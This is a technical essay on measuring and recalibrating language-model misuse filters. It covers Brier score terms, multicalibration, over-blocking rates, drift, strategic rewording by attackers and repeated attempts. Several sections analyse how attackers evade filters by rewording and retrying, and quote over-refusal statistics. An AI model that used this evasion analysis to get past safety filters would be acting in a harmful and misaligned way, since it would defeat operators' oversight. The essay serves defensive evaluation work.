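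Pooled ECE also needs a baseline for comparison. On the hijacking attacks, a filter that gave every message a score of 0 would have an ECE of 0.162, the base rate. Both Prompt-Guard models had an ECE of 0.159.

The attack-only error can be misleading when comparing filters because it combines two faults, poor ranking and a badly set threshold. Biswas also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model, as a detector, and its attack-only error on hijacking was 0.992, worse than ProtectAI-v2's 0.850. But Qwen's AUROC was 0.909, so it ranked the attacks well and mainly needed a lower threshold, whereas ProtectAI-v2 ranked them worse than chance. Biswas draws the same distinction and notes that only ProtectAI-v2's kind of failure requires better training.

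### Judging forecasts only when the event happened

Meteorologists and economists know this problem well. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to compare an ideal forecaster with one who adds a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the ideal forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second forecaster 6.96. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. If people judge forecasters only after disasters, forecasters can do well by always predicting disaster. Likewise, a filter that gives every message a score of 1 has zero error on attacks.

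*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains the effect with supermarket sales. If an item sells no units on some day, its forecast was too high, because a useful forecast is above zero and sales can't be negative. We can't judge from this whether the forecasts were good. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and then averaging the outcomes, as Murphy's reliability term does.

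*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (Foulley, 2021) describes a second decomposition of the Brier score, published by Murphy and Winkler in 1987, that groups forecasts by outcome. One of its terms compares the average score of all harmful messages with 1 and the average score of all harmless ones with 0, then squares the gaps and weights them by class size. For the example filter, this term is 0.0029. Perfect recalibration raises it to 0.0048, so it can't be used to measure miscalibration.

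The attack-only error is still useful because it does not depend on the base rate and testers can calculate it without harmless traffic. If a company keeps the same set of attacks and the same false alarm rate, a rising attack-only error shows that a new version of its filter more often rates attacks as harmless with high confidence. But the figure has to appear next to the results on harmless messages, and operators can't use it to decide whether to recalibrate or retrain the filter.

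### Splitting the terms by group

Calculating Murphy's terms separately for different kinds of messages is a better way to find hidden errors, like those for the Bangla and English messages at the example filter's middle level. Suppose a filter gives a score of 0.10 to 1,000 messages, of which 600 are coding questions and 400 contain a pasted document.

| Messages | Number | Harmful | Harm rate | Reliability | Uncertainty | Brier score |
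|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding questions | 600 | 12 | 2% | 0.0064 | 0.0196 | 0.0260 |
| Pasted documents | 400 | 88 | 22% | 0.0144 | 0.1716 | 0.1860 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |

The score looks perfectly calibrated when the messages are pooled, but it is five times the true rate for coding questions and less than half the true rate for documents. The reliability term averages 0.0096 across the two groups, which is how much the Brier score would fall if the filter scored each group at its true rate. With a threshold of 0.15, the operator would then block the documents instead of passing them.

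The groups have to depend on something the operator can see before anyone labels the message, such as its language or type. Harm categories need more care, because harmless messages don't have one. If an operator groups the messages that reviewers labelled as bioweapons requests, every message in the group is harmful, and the result is another attack-only measure. The operator should instead group all messages about biology, including the harmless ones.

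Published results suggest that both language and topic are worth checking. *CultureGuard* (2025) tested guard models in nine languages. Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 had an F1 of 82.7 in English but 41.8 in Japanese, and Llama Guard 3 ranged from 76.2 in English to 61.8 in Thai. F1 at a fixed threshold can't show whether the Japanese scores are too low or rank messages badly. If they are only too low, a separate recalibration curve for Japanese would fix them. On topics, Hu found that dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than general-purpose models, with an ECE of 0.13 against 0.205. But ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

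The formal version of this idea is multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) define it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* for a collection of groups, which may overlap. A filter is multicalibrated if, in every group and at every score, the true rate of misuse is within a small tolerance of the score. The groups could be all those that a small decision tree can pick out. Their algorithm adjusts a predictor repeatedly until it meets this condition, and they prove it can do so without increasing the predictor's squared error.

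Their definition deliberately excludes groups that nobody can identify until afterwards. They imagine a forecaster who gives every day a rain chance of 80% in one city and 20% in another, and it rains on exactly those shares of days. The first city's mayor complains that its sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The complaint is unreasonable, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Demanding high scores for all attacks is unreasonable for the same reason, unless something in the messages distinguishes the attacks.

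Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) write in *MCGrad* that companies have made little use of multicalibration because existing methods require people to specify the groups by hand, don't scale or can harm other measures of performance. They propose an algorithm meant to avoid these problems. For a misuse filter, the number of harmful messages in the sample also limits the number of groups, as it limits the number of bins.

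### Harmless messages with alarming words

Filters also make confident errors in the other direction, when they block harmless messages that contain alarming words. Biswas tested three detectors, which flagged 46%, 19% and 13% of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections, although their thresholds were meant to allow 1% false alarms. The same detectors missed most of the hijacking attacks, which used innocent wording. Biswas found that the detectors respond mainly to harmful content and not to injected instructions, which would explain both errors.

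Several recent papers measure this kind of over-blocking. *PGuard* (2026) introduces a guard model, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduces another called Arbiter, and *HE-Guardrail* (2026) includes a test of Llama Guard. XSTest, OR-Bench and PHTest all test filters on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| Filter | Harmless prompts | Share blocked | Source |
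|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | AlpacaEval, ordinary instructions | 1.4% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Llama Guard | OR-Bench | 2.2% | *HE-Guardrail* |
| Arbiter | XSTest | 4.8% | *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* |
| PGuard, best variant | XSTest and OR-Bench | 6.1% | *PGuard* |
| PGuard, other variants | XSTest and OR-Bench | 13.6–15.4% | *PGuard* |
| PGuard, all variants | Real text queries | 3.7–5.1% | *PGuard* |
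| LLaDA-Guard | PHTest | 12.1% | *Safety Reconstructed* |
| Largest Qwen3Guard | PHTest | 19.8% | *Safety Reconstructed* |

These rates can't be used as a ranking because the prompts differ. Some are also imprecise. XSTest has only 250 harmless prompts, so Arbiter's 4.8% represents 12 false alarms and is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 8%.

Tests with only harmless prompts have the reverse weakness of tests with only attacks, because a filter that scores every message 0 gets a perfect result. ShieldGemma 27B flagged just 2% of PHTest, but its average F1 on datasets with harmful messages was 36 out of 100. Llama Guard flagged more harmless prompts in *HE-Guardrail* than two rival detectors, which flagged under 0.2%, but it also stopped more attacks.

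Unlike attacks, messages with alarming words can be identified by an operator in advance. This group should include harmful messages too. Suppose 60 of the 200 messages at the example filter's top level contain words like "kill" or "shoot", and only 15 of those 60 are harmful. Of the other 140, 127 are harmful. The score of 0.90 is then about right for the 140, where the harm rate is 91%, but far too high for the 60, where it is 25%.

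Recalibrating the whole level to 0.71 would not change any decision at a threshold of 0.5. Giving the two groups separate scores of 0.25 and 0.91 would let the 60 messages pass, which would reduce false blocks from 58 to 13 but raise misses from 58 to 73. An operator who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false block would use a threshold of 0.1 and still block both groups. The separate scores are useful to both operators, but a list of exempt words would suit only the one with the 0.5 threshold.

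To reduce over-blocking in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the policy behind its biology classifier with detailed exemptions for benign uses, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. This changed the event being predicted as well as the filter, so Brier scores from before and after would not be comparable without new labels. Anthropic reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

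Studies of over-refusal by the model itself usually rely on a refusal classifier, and calibration figures for these classifiers are hard to find. Often there is no score to calibrate. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), for instance, uses WildGuard's yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer is a refusal. If the expected text is missing from WildGuard's output, the evaluation counts the answer as compliance, which can make over-refusal look rarer than it is. False alarms make it look more common. If a model refuses 5% of harmless prompts, and the classifier mistakes 2% of helpful answers for refusals and misses 10% of real refusals, the measured rate is 6.4%.

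### Weighting harmful messages by severity

An operator might try to make grave misses count by giving harmful messages more weight in the Brier score. But Lerch and colleagues point out that a proper score stops being proper if its weights depend on the outcome. Suppose each harmful message counts w times and each harmless one counts once. For a message with a true probability q of being harmful, the expected weighted error is

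w q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and it is lowest at

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

A filter gets the best expected weighted score by multiplying the true odds of harm by w, as if harmful messages were w times as common. With w = 50, its best output for a message with a 2% chance of being harmful is 0.505.

The example filter happens to give nearly the best scores for w = 5:

| Harm score | True harm rate | Best score for w = 5 |
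|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 5% | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 71% | 0.92 |

If we calculate Murphy's terms with these weights, the reliability term falls from 0.0026 to 0.00005. The filter looks almost perfectly calibrated, although its scores haven't changed and only 5% of the messages it scores at 0.20 are harmful. The weighted terms no longer describe how often messages are harmful.

This can lead an operator to count severity twice. If the scores already include a weight of 5, a threshold of 0.1 makes a miss count 45 times as much as a false block instead of nine times. Large weights also make estimates unstable. If one request about a pathogen has a weight of 1,000 and the other 199 harmful messages each have a weight of 1, the result depends mostly on whether the audit found that request.

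Weights remain safe if they depend only on what the operator knows before labelling. If an operator counts every message about pathogens 100 times, whether it is harmful or harmless, the best score for each message is still its true probability of being harmful. But when messages on several topics share a score, the weighted harm rate at that score will mostly reflect the pathogen messages, so separate results for each topic are easier to interpret.

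Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, weight thresholds instead of outcomes. The ordinary Brier score averages evenly over thresholds, but theirs gives more weight to the thresholds that matter for the decision. The weighted score remains proper and still splits into calibration, discrimination and uncertainty. One of their weightings, the Beta(2, 8) distribution, peaks at a threshold of 1/8, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm.

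With this curve, the example filter's middle level accounts for over 99% of the miscalibration, up from 70% under the ordinary Brier score. The top level's share falls from 28% to almost nothing because the curve puts hardly any weight on thresholds between 0.71 and 0.90. The bottom level contributes less than 1%, so this curve is still a poor choice for an operator who fears rare catastrophic misses. That operator needs a curve concentrated at much lower thresholds, applied only to topics where a miss could be catastrophic.

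## What changes when attackers respond to the filter

Murphy's equation is exact for any set of labelled messages, but using last month's reliability and resolution to predict next month's requires two assumptions. The first is that future messages resemble the tested ones, so each score keeps about the same harm rate and share of traffic. The second is that the harm scores don't affect what people send.

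Weather forecasts meet the second assumption, because a forecast doesn't change the chance of rain. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in an early paper on scoring rules in 1956, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Most later work also relies on it. People trying to get past a misuse filter violate this assumption, because they can reword a blocked message and try again, and they can share wording that works. The *WildChat* paper (2024) reports that many of the jailbreak prompts in its collection of chatbot conversations were exact copies of prompts circulating online.

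### The example filter after an attack

Suppose attackers find a way to reword messages that lowers their harm score from 0.90 to 0.01, and they use it on 100 of the 142 harmful messages that would otherwise score at the example filter's top level. The requests are as harmful as before, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages at score 0.01 | 18 of 9,000 (0.2%) | 118 of 9,100 (1.3%) |
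| Harmful messages at score 0.20 | 40 of 800 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Harmful messages at score 0.90 | 142 of 200 (71%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Miss rate with a threshold of 0.5 | 29% | 79% |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Reliability | 0.0026 | 0.0041 |
| Resolution | 0.0099 | 0.0017 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Brier score | 0.0123 | 0.0220 |

The Brier score is now worse than the 0.0196 that would result from always forecasting the base rate. The loss of resolution accounts for 84% of the increase in the score, and recalibration cannot reverse it. Even with perfect recalibration, the skill score would be only 0.09, compared with 0.50 before the attack.

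Calibration at individual levels is a misleading guide to what went wrong. The bottom level contains all the new misses, but it looks better calibrated than before because its score of 0.01, once five times the true harm rate, is now close to the true rate of 1.3%. The top level looks badly overconfident, with a score of 0.90 and a harm rate of 42%. But the filter still gives that score to the same 58 harmless messages, and the harm rate fell only because fewer harmful messages now get it. If the operator lowered the top score to 0.42 and kept a threshold of 0.5, the filter would block nothing.

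The reliability term can improve during an attack. An attacker facing a threshold of 0.5 only needs a score below 0.5. If the 100 messages had moved to the middle level instead, the miss rate would also be 79%, but the middle level's harm rate would rise from 5% to 16%, much closer to its score of 0.20. Reliability would be 0.0025, slightly better than before the attack, but resolution would fall to 0.0035.

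For a filter that was perfectly calibrated before the attack, summing the recalibrated scores of the messages that pass still gives an estimate of 58 misses. The estimate was correct then, but the true number is now 158.

### What the operator would see

If reviewers label only the messages that score 0.20 or higher and the operator counts the rest as harmless, the measured Brier score improves slightly during the attack, from 0.0105 to 0.0104, even though the true score nearly doubles.

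Measured reliability rises from 0.0026 to 0.0042 and measured resolution falls from 0.0100 to 0.0019, but the labelled messages would look exactly the same if the 100 attackers had given up. The only other trace of them is that the bottom level has 9,100 messages instead of 9,000, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Since the operator now finds 82 harmful messages instead of 182, they might well conclude that the filter has deterred more than half of the misuse.

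A random audit of the bottom level would reveal the difference. Among 1,000 messages, reviewers would find about 13 harmful ones instead of 2. If the harm rate were still 0.2%, fewer than one audit in a million would find at least 13. An audit of only 100 messages could miss the change, because reviewers would find no harmful ones about a quarter of the time even after the attack.

### Drift that is not a response

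Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, such as new users or new topics. This passive drift breaks only the first assumption. Tests that split a dataset at random can't detect it, because old and new messages end up in both the training and test data. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), any claim about future performance requires a split by time, but most security benchmarks lack the dates needed to make one.

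Another way to test for distribution shift is to hold out a whole dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) does this for classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, using 18 datasets of harmless prompts, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the other 17, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four language models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

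A likely reason is that most of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, the classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of harmless Enron emails when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17% when it had not. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

Some of the drop may come from calibration rather than ranking. Fomin pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets to calculate the AUROC, and the best threshold varied widely between datasets. If all scores for one dataset are too high, the pooled AUROC falls even if the ranking within that dataset is good. Recalibrating for each dataset would fix this, but it requires labels from the new traffic.

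*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for moderating toxic comments that is designed to detect such changes. It runs several monitors and updates the classifier if any of them raises an alarm. In one test, a classifier trained on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset was applied to newer ones. The monitor for overall changes in the text read 0.08, well below its alarm level of 0.30, even though the share of all comments that were toxic but missed had risen by 1.2 percentage points.

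In this test, the only monitors that raised an alarm used human annotations, either of attacks on identity groups or of toxicity itself. Those that used only the text or the classifier's scores raised none. The same would happen with the example filter under attack. The score-based monitors raise an alarm only for increases, but the filter's average harm score falls from 0.043 to 0.034 and its scores look slightly more certain on average. The share of traffic that is harmful but missed rises by one percentage point, twice the alarm level in *DriftGuard*, but measuring that share requires labels.

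Score-based monitors did work in a second test with a larger change. The classifier had been trained on one dataset of toxic comments and was then tested on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people had gathered to be hard for classifiers. It caught 71% of the toxic examples, and 85% after an update on 800 selected examples.

That improvement is smaller than it looks. The update included a new threshold, which Xin and colleagues chose aiming to catch 85%. The published figures imply that false alarms also rose, from 63% to 71% of harmless comments. The resolution of the verdicts works out at 0.002 before the update and 0.008 after, out of an uncertainty of 0.247. The updated classifier separated toxic comments from harmless ones a little better, but mostly it flagged more of both.

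Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured drift over a longer period in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Without retraining, it missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless queries. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, reduced the miss rate to 0.3%.

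Most of the jailbreaks in this dataset come from a simulation. The team took 76 jailbreak templates from a website and sampled them based on how many votes each had and how fast it was gaining more. The speed of the drift therefore depends partly on assumptions about how users choose between jailbreaks.

The team also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Jailbreaks in 2023 changed partly because AI companies trained their models to resist the known ones, but not in response to this detector, which did not exist yet. Retraining on the detector's own verdicts works only if the drift is slow enough for most of those verdicts to be right. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts from two kinds of automated attack that were not in the dataset. A detector that labels such attacks as harmless and then trains on those labels may become even worse at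 catching them.

Good results under passive drift are weak evidence that a filter will work against an adaptive attacker, someone who changes their messages in response to what the filter blocks. Fomin makes this point and cites 2025 robustness tests in which adaptive attackers bypassed twelve recent defences.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In one example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues judge each model by its performative risk, which is its average loss on the data that result from using that model.

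The Brier score is no longer proper when attackers respond to the filter. In the earlier proof, the true probability q was fixed, so only the term (p − q)² depended on the reported probability p. If q changes with p, the second term q(1 − q) changes too, and a forecaster can improve the score by reporting a p that makes outcomes more predictable.

In a version of the paper's coin-toss example, two kinds of coin are equally common, one with a 0.7 chance of heads and the other with a 0.3 chance. A forecast above 0.5 raises the coin's chance of heads by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 0.5, and a forecast below 0.5 lowers it by the same rule. A forecast of 0.75 for the first kind therefore raises its chance from 0.70 to 0.75, which matches the forecast.

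| | Calibrated forecasts | Forecasts with the best Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the two kinds | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| Resulting chances of heads | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.77 and 0.23 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Resolution | 0.0625 | 0.0711 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

Exaggerating makes the forecasts slightly wrong but moves the two kinds of coin further apart, and resolution improves more than reliability worsens. Boeken and colleagues prove that standard scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts in such cases.

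Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would leave it unchanged. The calibrated forecasts in the table are stable, although they don't have the lowest performative risk. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. This may not hold for a filter if attackers all switch to new wording as soon as it blocks the old one.

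Calibration can be even less useful than in the coin example. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that one can always find forecasts that are calibrated on the outcomes they cause, but also proves that such forecasts may explain none of the variance in those outcomes. The proof uses an event whose probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 lower than the forecast otherwise.

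No single forecast can be correct here. Suppose the forecaster picks at random between 0.5 and 0.501. The event then happens 51% of the time after the first forecast and 49.1% after the second, so the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.5005. Grouping by exact forecast would show two gaps of 0.01 in opposite directions, but any bin that contains both forecasts shows perfect calibration. The Brier score is 0.25, the same as for always forecasting the base rate.

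A forecaster who always predicted 0 would do far better. The event would then happen only 1% of the time, giving a Brier score of 0.01. Resolution would be zero, and the whole improvement would come from uncertainty falling from 0.25 to 0.0099. Murphy designed the uncertainty term to be independent of the forecaster, but it depends on the forecaster when forecasts change outcomes.

A misuse filter can change the outcome it predicts if the event is that the model gives a harmful answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the example filter blocks every message at its top score level, so the rate of harmful answers there falls to zero. A high score then looks wrong even if it accurately predicted what would have happened without blocking. Boeken and colleagues recommend making the forecast conditional on the action that follows it. Here, the filter would predict how likely a harmful answer would be if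 it let the message through.

### When attackers change the message

The theorem in the 2025 paper covers only changes in outcomes and assumes that the inputs stay the same. For an event like "this message breaks the policy", a harm score can change the inputs, because it can affect which messages people send, but it can't change whether a given message breaks the policy.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) study this case in *Strategic Classification*, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction. One player publishes a classifier, and the other sees it and may change an input, at a cost, before submitting it. The correct label is still that of the original input. In their opening example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do better and uses the number of books in admissions, so parents fill their attics with unread books.

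The second player changes an input only if that turns a rejection into an acceptance and the player loses less by making the change than it gains from the acceptance. By this logic, the 100 messages that moved in the example attack are the ones the attacker could reword with little loss. The loss is large if rewording destroys what makes a message useful to its sender. The paper's example is a spammer whose message contains a link to malware. Removing the link would help the message get past a spam filter, but the message would no longer serve its purpose.

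The classifier's designer can anticipate such changes. If parents can afford up to 50 extra books, a school that wants children from homes with at least 100 books can require 150. The equivalent for a misuse filter is a lower threshold, but that forces harmless users to reword their messages too. It also doesn't help if rewording lowers a harmful message's score to 0.01, the score 91% of the example filter's traffic gets.

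Keeping the filter secret offers limited protection because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to an estimate based on its past versions. After a filter is updated, such attackers may keep using wording suited to the old version, so the filter could look better in a test soon after the update than in later ones.

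Harmless users also reword messages, and this helps the filter. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that strategic changes hurt a classifier only when they come from people who should be rejected. Suppose the senders of the 58 harmless messages at the example filter's top level also find wording that scores 0.01. The Brier score after the attack then improves from 0.0220 to 0.0173, and the harm rate at the top level rises from 42% to 100%. So the harm rate among blocked messages may go up or down during an attack, depending on whether harmful or harmless users learn to avoid the filter faster.

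The assumption that the correct label never changes is a simplification. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) separates changes in inputs from any changes in outcomes they cause, and *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies people whose efforts to be accepted also make them better qualified. Someone who waters down a harmful request until it passes the filter may end up with a harmless one. Rewording can also make outcomes worse. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, disguised requests got harmful answers more often.

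### Attackers who keep trying

The Brier score and the miss rate are averages over messages, but a persistent attacker needs only one message to get through. If each attempt independently has a chance p of getting past the filter, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

The 29% miss rate on DynaHate is also the example filter's miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 before the attack. At that rate, an attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.71⁵ = 82% chance of succeeding at least once. Even a low miss rate offers little protection against many attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts.

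Averages over messages count every blocked attempt as a success for the filter, even if the attacker later gets through. If all attackers kept trying until one message passed, each would send about 3.4 messages on average. The filter would still block 71% of harmful messages, but every attacker would succeed.

The formula overstates the attacker's chance of success over repeated attempts if some requests are much easier to block than others. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) shows that replacing unequal chances with their average has this effect. The table compares three cases in which the average miss rate is 29%.

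| Attempts | Every request has a 29% chance | Half have a 50% chance, half 8% | 29% always pass, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 82% | 65% | 29% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 91% | 29% |

Adaptive attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from each block instead of repeating an attempt with the same odds. The real figure could therefore be higher or lower than 82%. To find it, a tester has to count successes per attacker or per request and state how many attempts were allowed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that even the same number of attempts can take very different amounts of computing.

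Repeated attempts also give the operator more chances to notice an attacker. At a miss rate of 29%, someone who makes five independent attempts has a 99.8% chance of being blocked at least once. If the operator suspends an account after its first block, the attacker's chance of success per account falls from 82% to 29%. But before the attack, 58 of the example filter's 200 blocks were of harmless messages, so many of the suspended users would be innocent. An attacker with five accounts would also have an 82% chance of success again.

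## Recalibrating continuously under attack

If attackers keep changing their messages, a recalibration curve fitted last month soon goes out of date. An operator could update the curve after every new label. Theorists have proved strong guarantees for this approach, even against an opponent who knows the method. But the guarantees require far more labels than most operators have, and they cover the Brier score but not the decision about what to block.

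### A game against an adversary

The guarantees come from a game with T rounds. In each round, a forecaster states the probability of an event and an adversary decides whether the event happens. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and all earlier rounds, but has to choose before seeing the current forecast. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, measure the forecaster's total calibration error:

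total calibration error = Σ |m_k − p_k n_k|

Here n_k is the number of rounds with forecast p_k, and m_k is the number of those rounds in which the event happened. Dividing the total by T gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can keep the expected total calibration error over T rounds below a constant times T^(2/3), whatever the adversary does. The ECE therefore shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains where the exponent comes from. If the forecaster uses only m different values, rounding contributes at most about T/m to the total, and the remaining mismatches between forecasts and outcomes at those values together contribute about √(mT). With a million rounds and 100 values, both contributions are about 10,000, which is T^(2/3).

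The forecaster has to randomise. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes how an adversary that can predict the forecast can defeat it, by making the event happen if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and preventing it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 0.5. One early method avoids this by choosing at random between two neighbouring values, such as 0.45 and 0.55, where the event has happened more often than forecast at the lower value and less often than forecast at the upper one. The adversary doesn't know which value will be chosen, so it can't reliably worsen the calibration at either.

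Gupta and Ramdas also show that a forecaster can avoid randomising by stating a narrow interval, such as 0.45 to 0.55, if the judge counts whichever end is closer to the outcome. With ten values and a tolerance of 0.05, this method keeps the calibration error beyond that tolerance to at most 10/T.

Foster and Vohra's exponent of 2/3 remained the best known for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025. They reduced the problem to a board game in which one player points to empty cells and the other fills them with plus and minus signs. The signs represent leftover errors at particular forecast values, and later rounds can cancel some of these errors. Zhang turned their result into an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, but a million rounds would take about 2 × 10²² steps, ignoring constants. In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson gave the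 first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629.

Part of the difficulty comes from using ECE as the error measure. If a forecaster says 0.5 every time and the event happens half the time, the ECE is zero. Adding a tiny, different amount to each forecast puts every round in its own group, and the ECE jumps to about 0.5. Smooth calibration error avoids this jump by treating nearby forecasts as nearly the same. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) proves that the best possible total for this measure over T rounds grows as √T.

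Their adversary tracks the gap between total outcomes and total forecasts. While the gap is small, the adversary makes the event slightly more likely if outcomes exceed forecasts and slightly less likely if they fall short, so a forecaster who tries to close the gap makes errors elsewhere. Once the gap reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, so the gap cannot shrink.

| Result | Total calibration error | For a million rounds, ignoring constants |
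|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, upper bound | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson, upper bound | T^0.6629 | 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues, lower bound | T^0.5439 | 1,830 |
| Ji and Gu, smooth calibration, upper and lower bounds | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The differences between the upper bounds hardly matter to an operator. Even the oldest bound gives an ECE of about 0.01 after a million messages, ignoring the constant factor.

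### Calibrated forecasts without any skill

None of these forecasters needs to know anything about the event. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. In their example, it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. The third row of the table adds a forecaster who recognises the pattern but gives probabilities too close to 50%.

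| Forecast on odd and even days | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75%, 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The cautious forecaster is miscalibrated but far more useful than the one who always says 50%. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) makes the same point about a predictor that always gives the average.

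A vendor could therefore sell a filter that never reads the messages and guarantee low calibration error on any traffic, as long as someone supplied the labels. A buyer should also ask for the filter's resolution on the buyer's own traffic.

### Calibeating

Foster and Hart then ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. In hindsight this is easy, because one can replace each score with the harm rate observed at that score. They show that a forecaster can do almost as well without hindsight. Applied to a misuse filter, their procedure has four steps:

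1. The filter gives a new message a score.
2. The operator finds all earlier messages with the same score.
3. The share of those messages that were harmful becomes the new score. If there are none, any number will do.
4. After a reviewer labels the message, the operator adds it to the record for that score.

Here are the first five messages that the example filter scores at 0.90, in an invented order:

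| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New score | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The procedure uses the original score only to identify a group. If a programming error swapped the scores of 0.01 and 0.90, the procedure would correct the mistake after receiving enough labels.

Foster and Hart call this "calibeating", because the new scores beat the original Brier score by nearly the whole reliability term. In other words, their Brier score approaches the original filter's refinement. The proof compares the running harm rate with the final one. Let y_i be the i-th outcome in a group of n messages, h_(i−1) the harm rate before that message and h_n the final harm rate. Then

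Σ (y_i − h_n)² = Σ (1 − 1/i)(y_i − h_(i−1))²

The left side is the squared error with hindsight. Without the factor (1 − 1/i), the right side would be the squared error of the running rates. The running rates' squared error is therefore larger by Σ (1/i)(y_i − h_(i−1))², which is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and so at most ln n + 1. This bound holds whatever order the outcomes come in, even if an adversary chose them, and the procedure doesn't need to randomise.

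For K score levels and N messages, Foster and Hart's bound is

new Brier score − original refinement ≤ K(ln N + 1)/N

They also give a version that starts each group at 0.5. For the n-th message in a group, the new score is (1 − 1/n) times the running harm rate plus 0.5/n. This makes the bound four times smaller. They also prove that no procedure can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than ln N / N.

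| Bound for three score levels | 10,000 messages | 1,000,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Running harm rate | 0.0031 | 0.00004 |
| Version that starts at 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.00001 |

The example filter's reliability term is 0.0026, so recalibration could lower its Brier score by at most that much. At 10,000 messages, the bound for the basic procedure is larger than 0.0026, so the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. At a million messages, the bound is less than 2% of the possible reduction.

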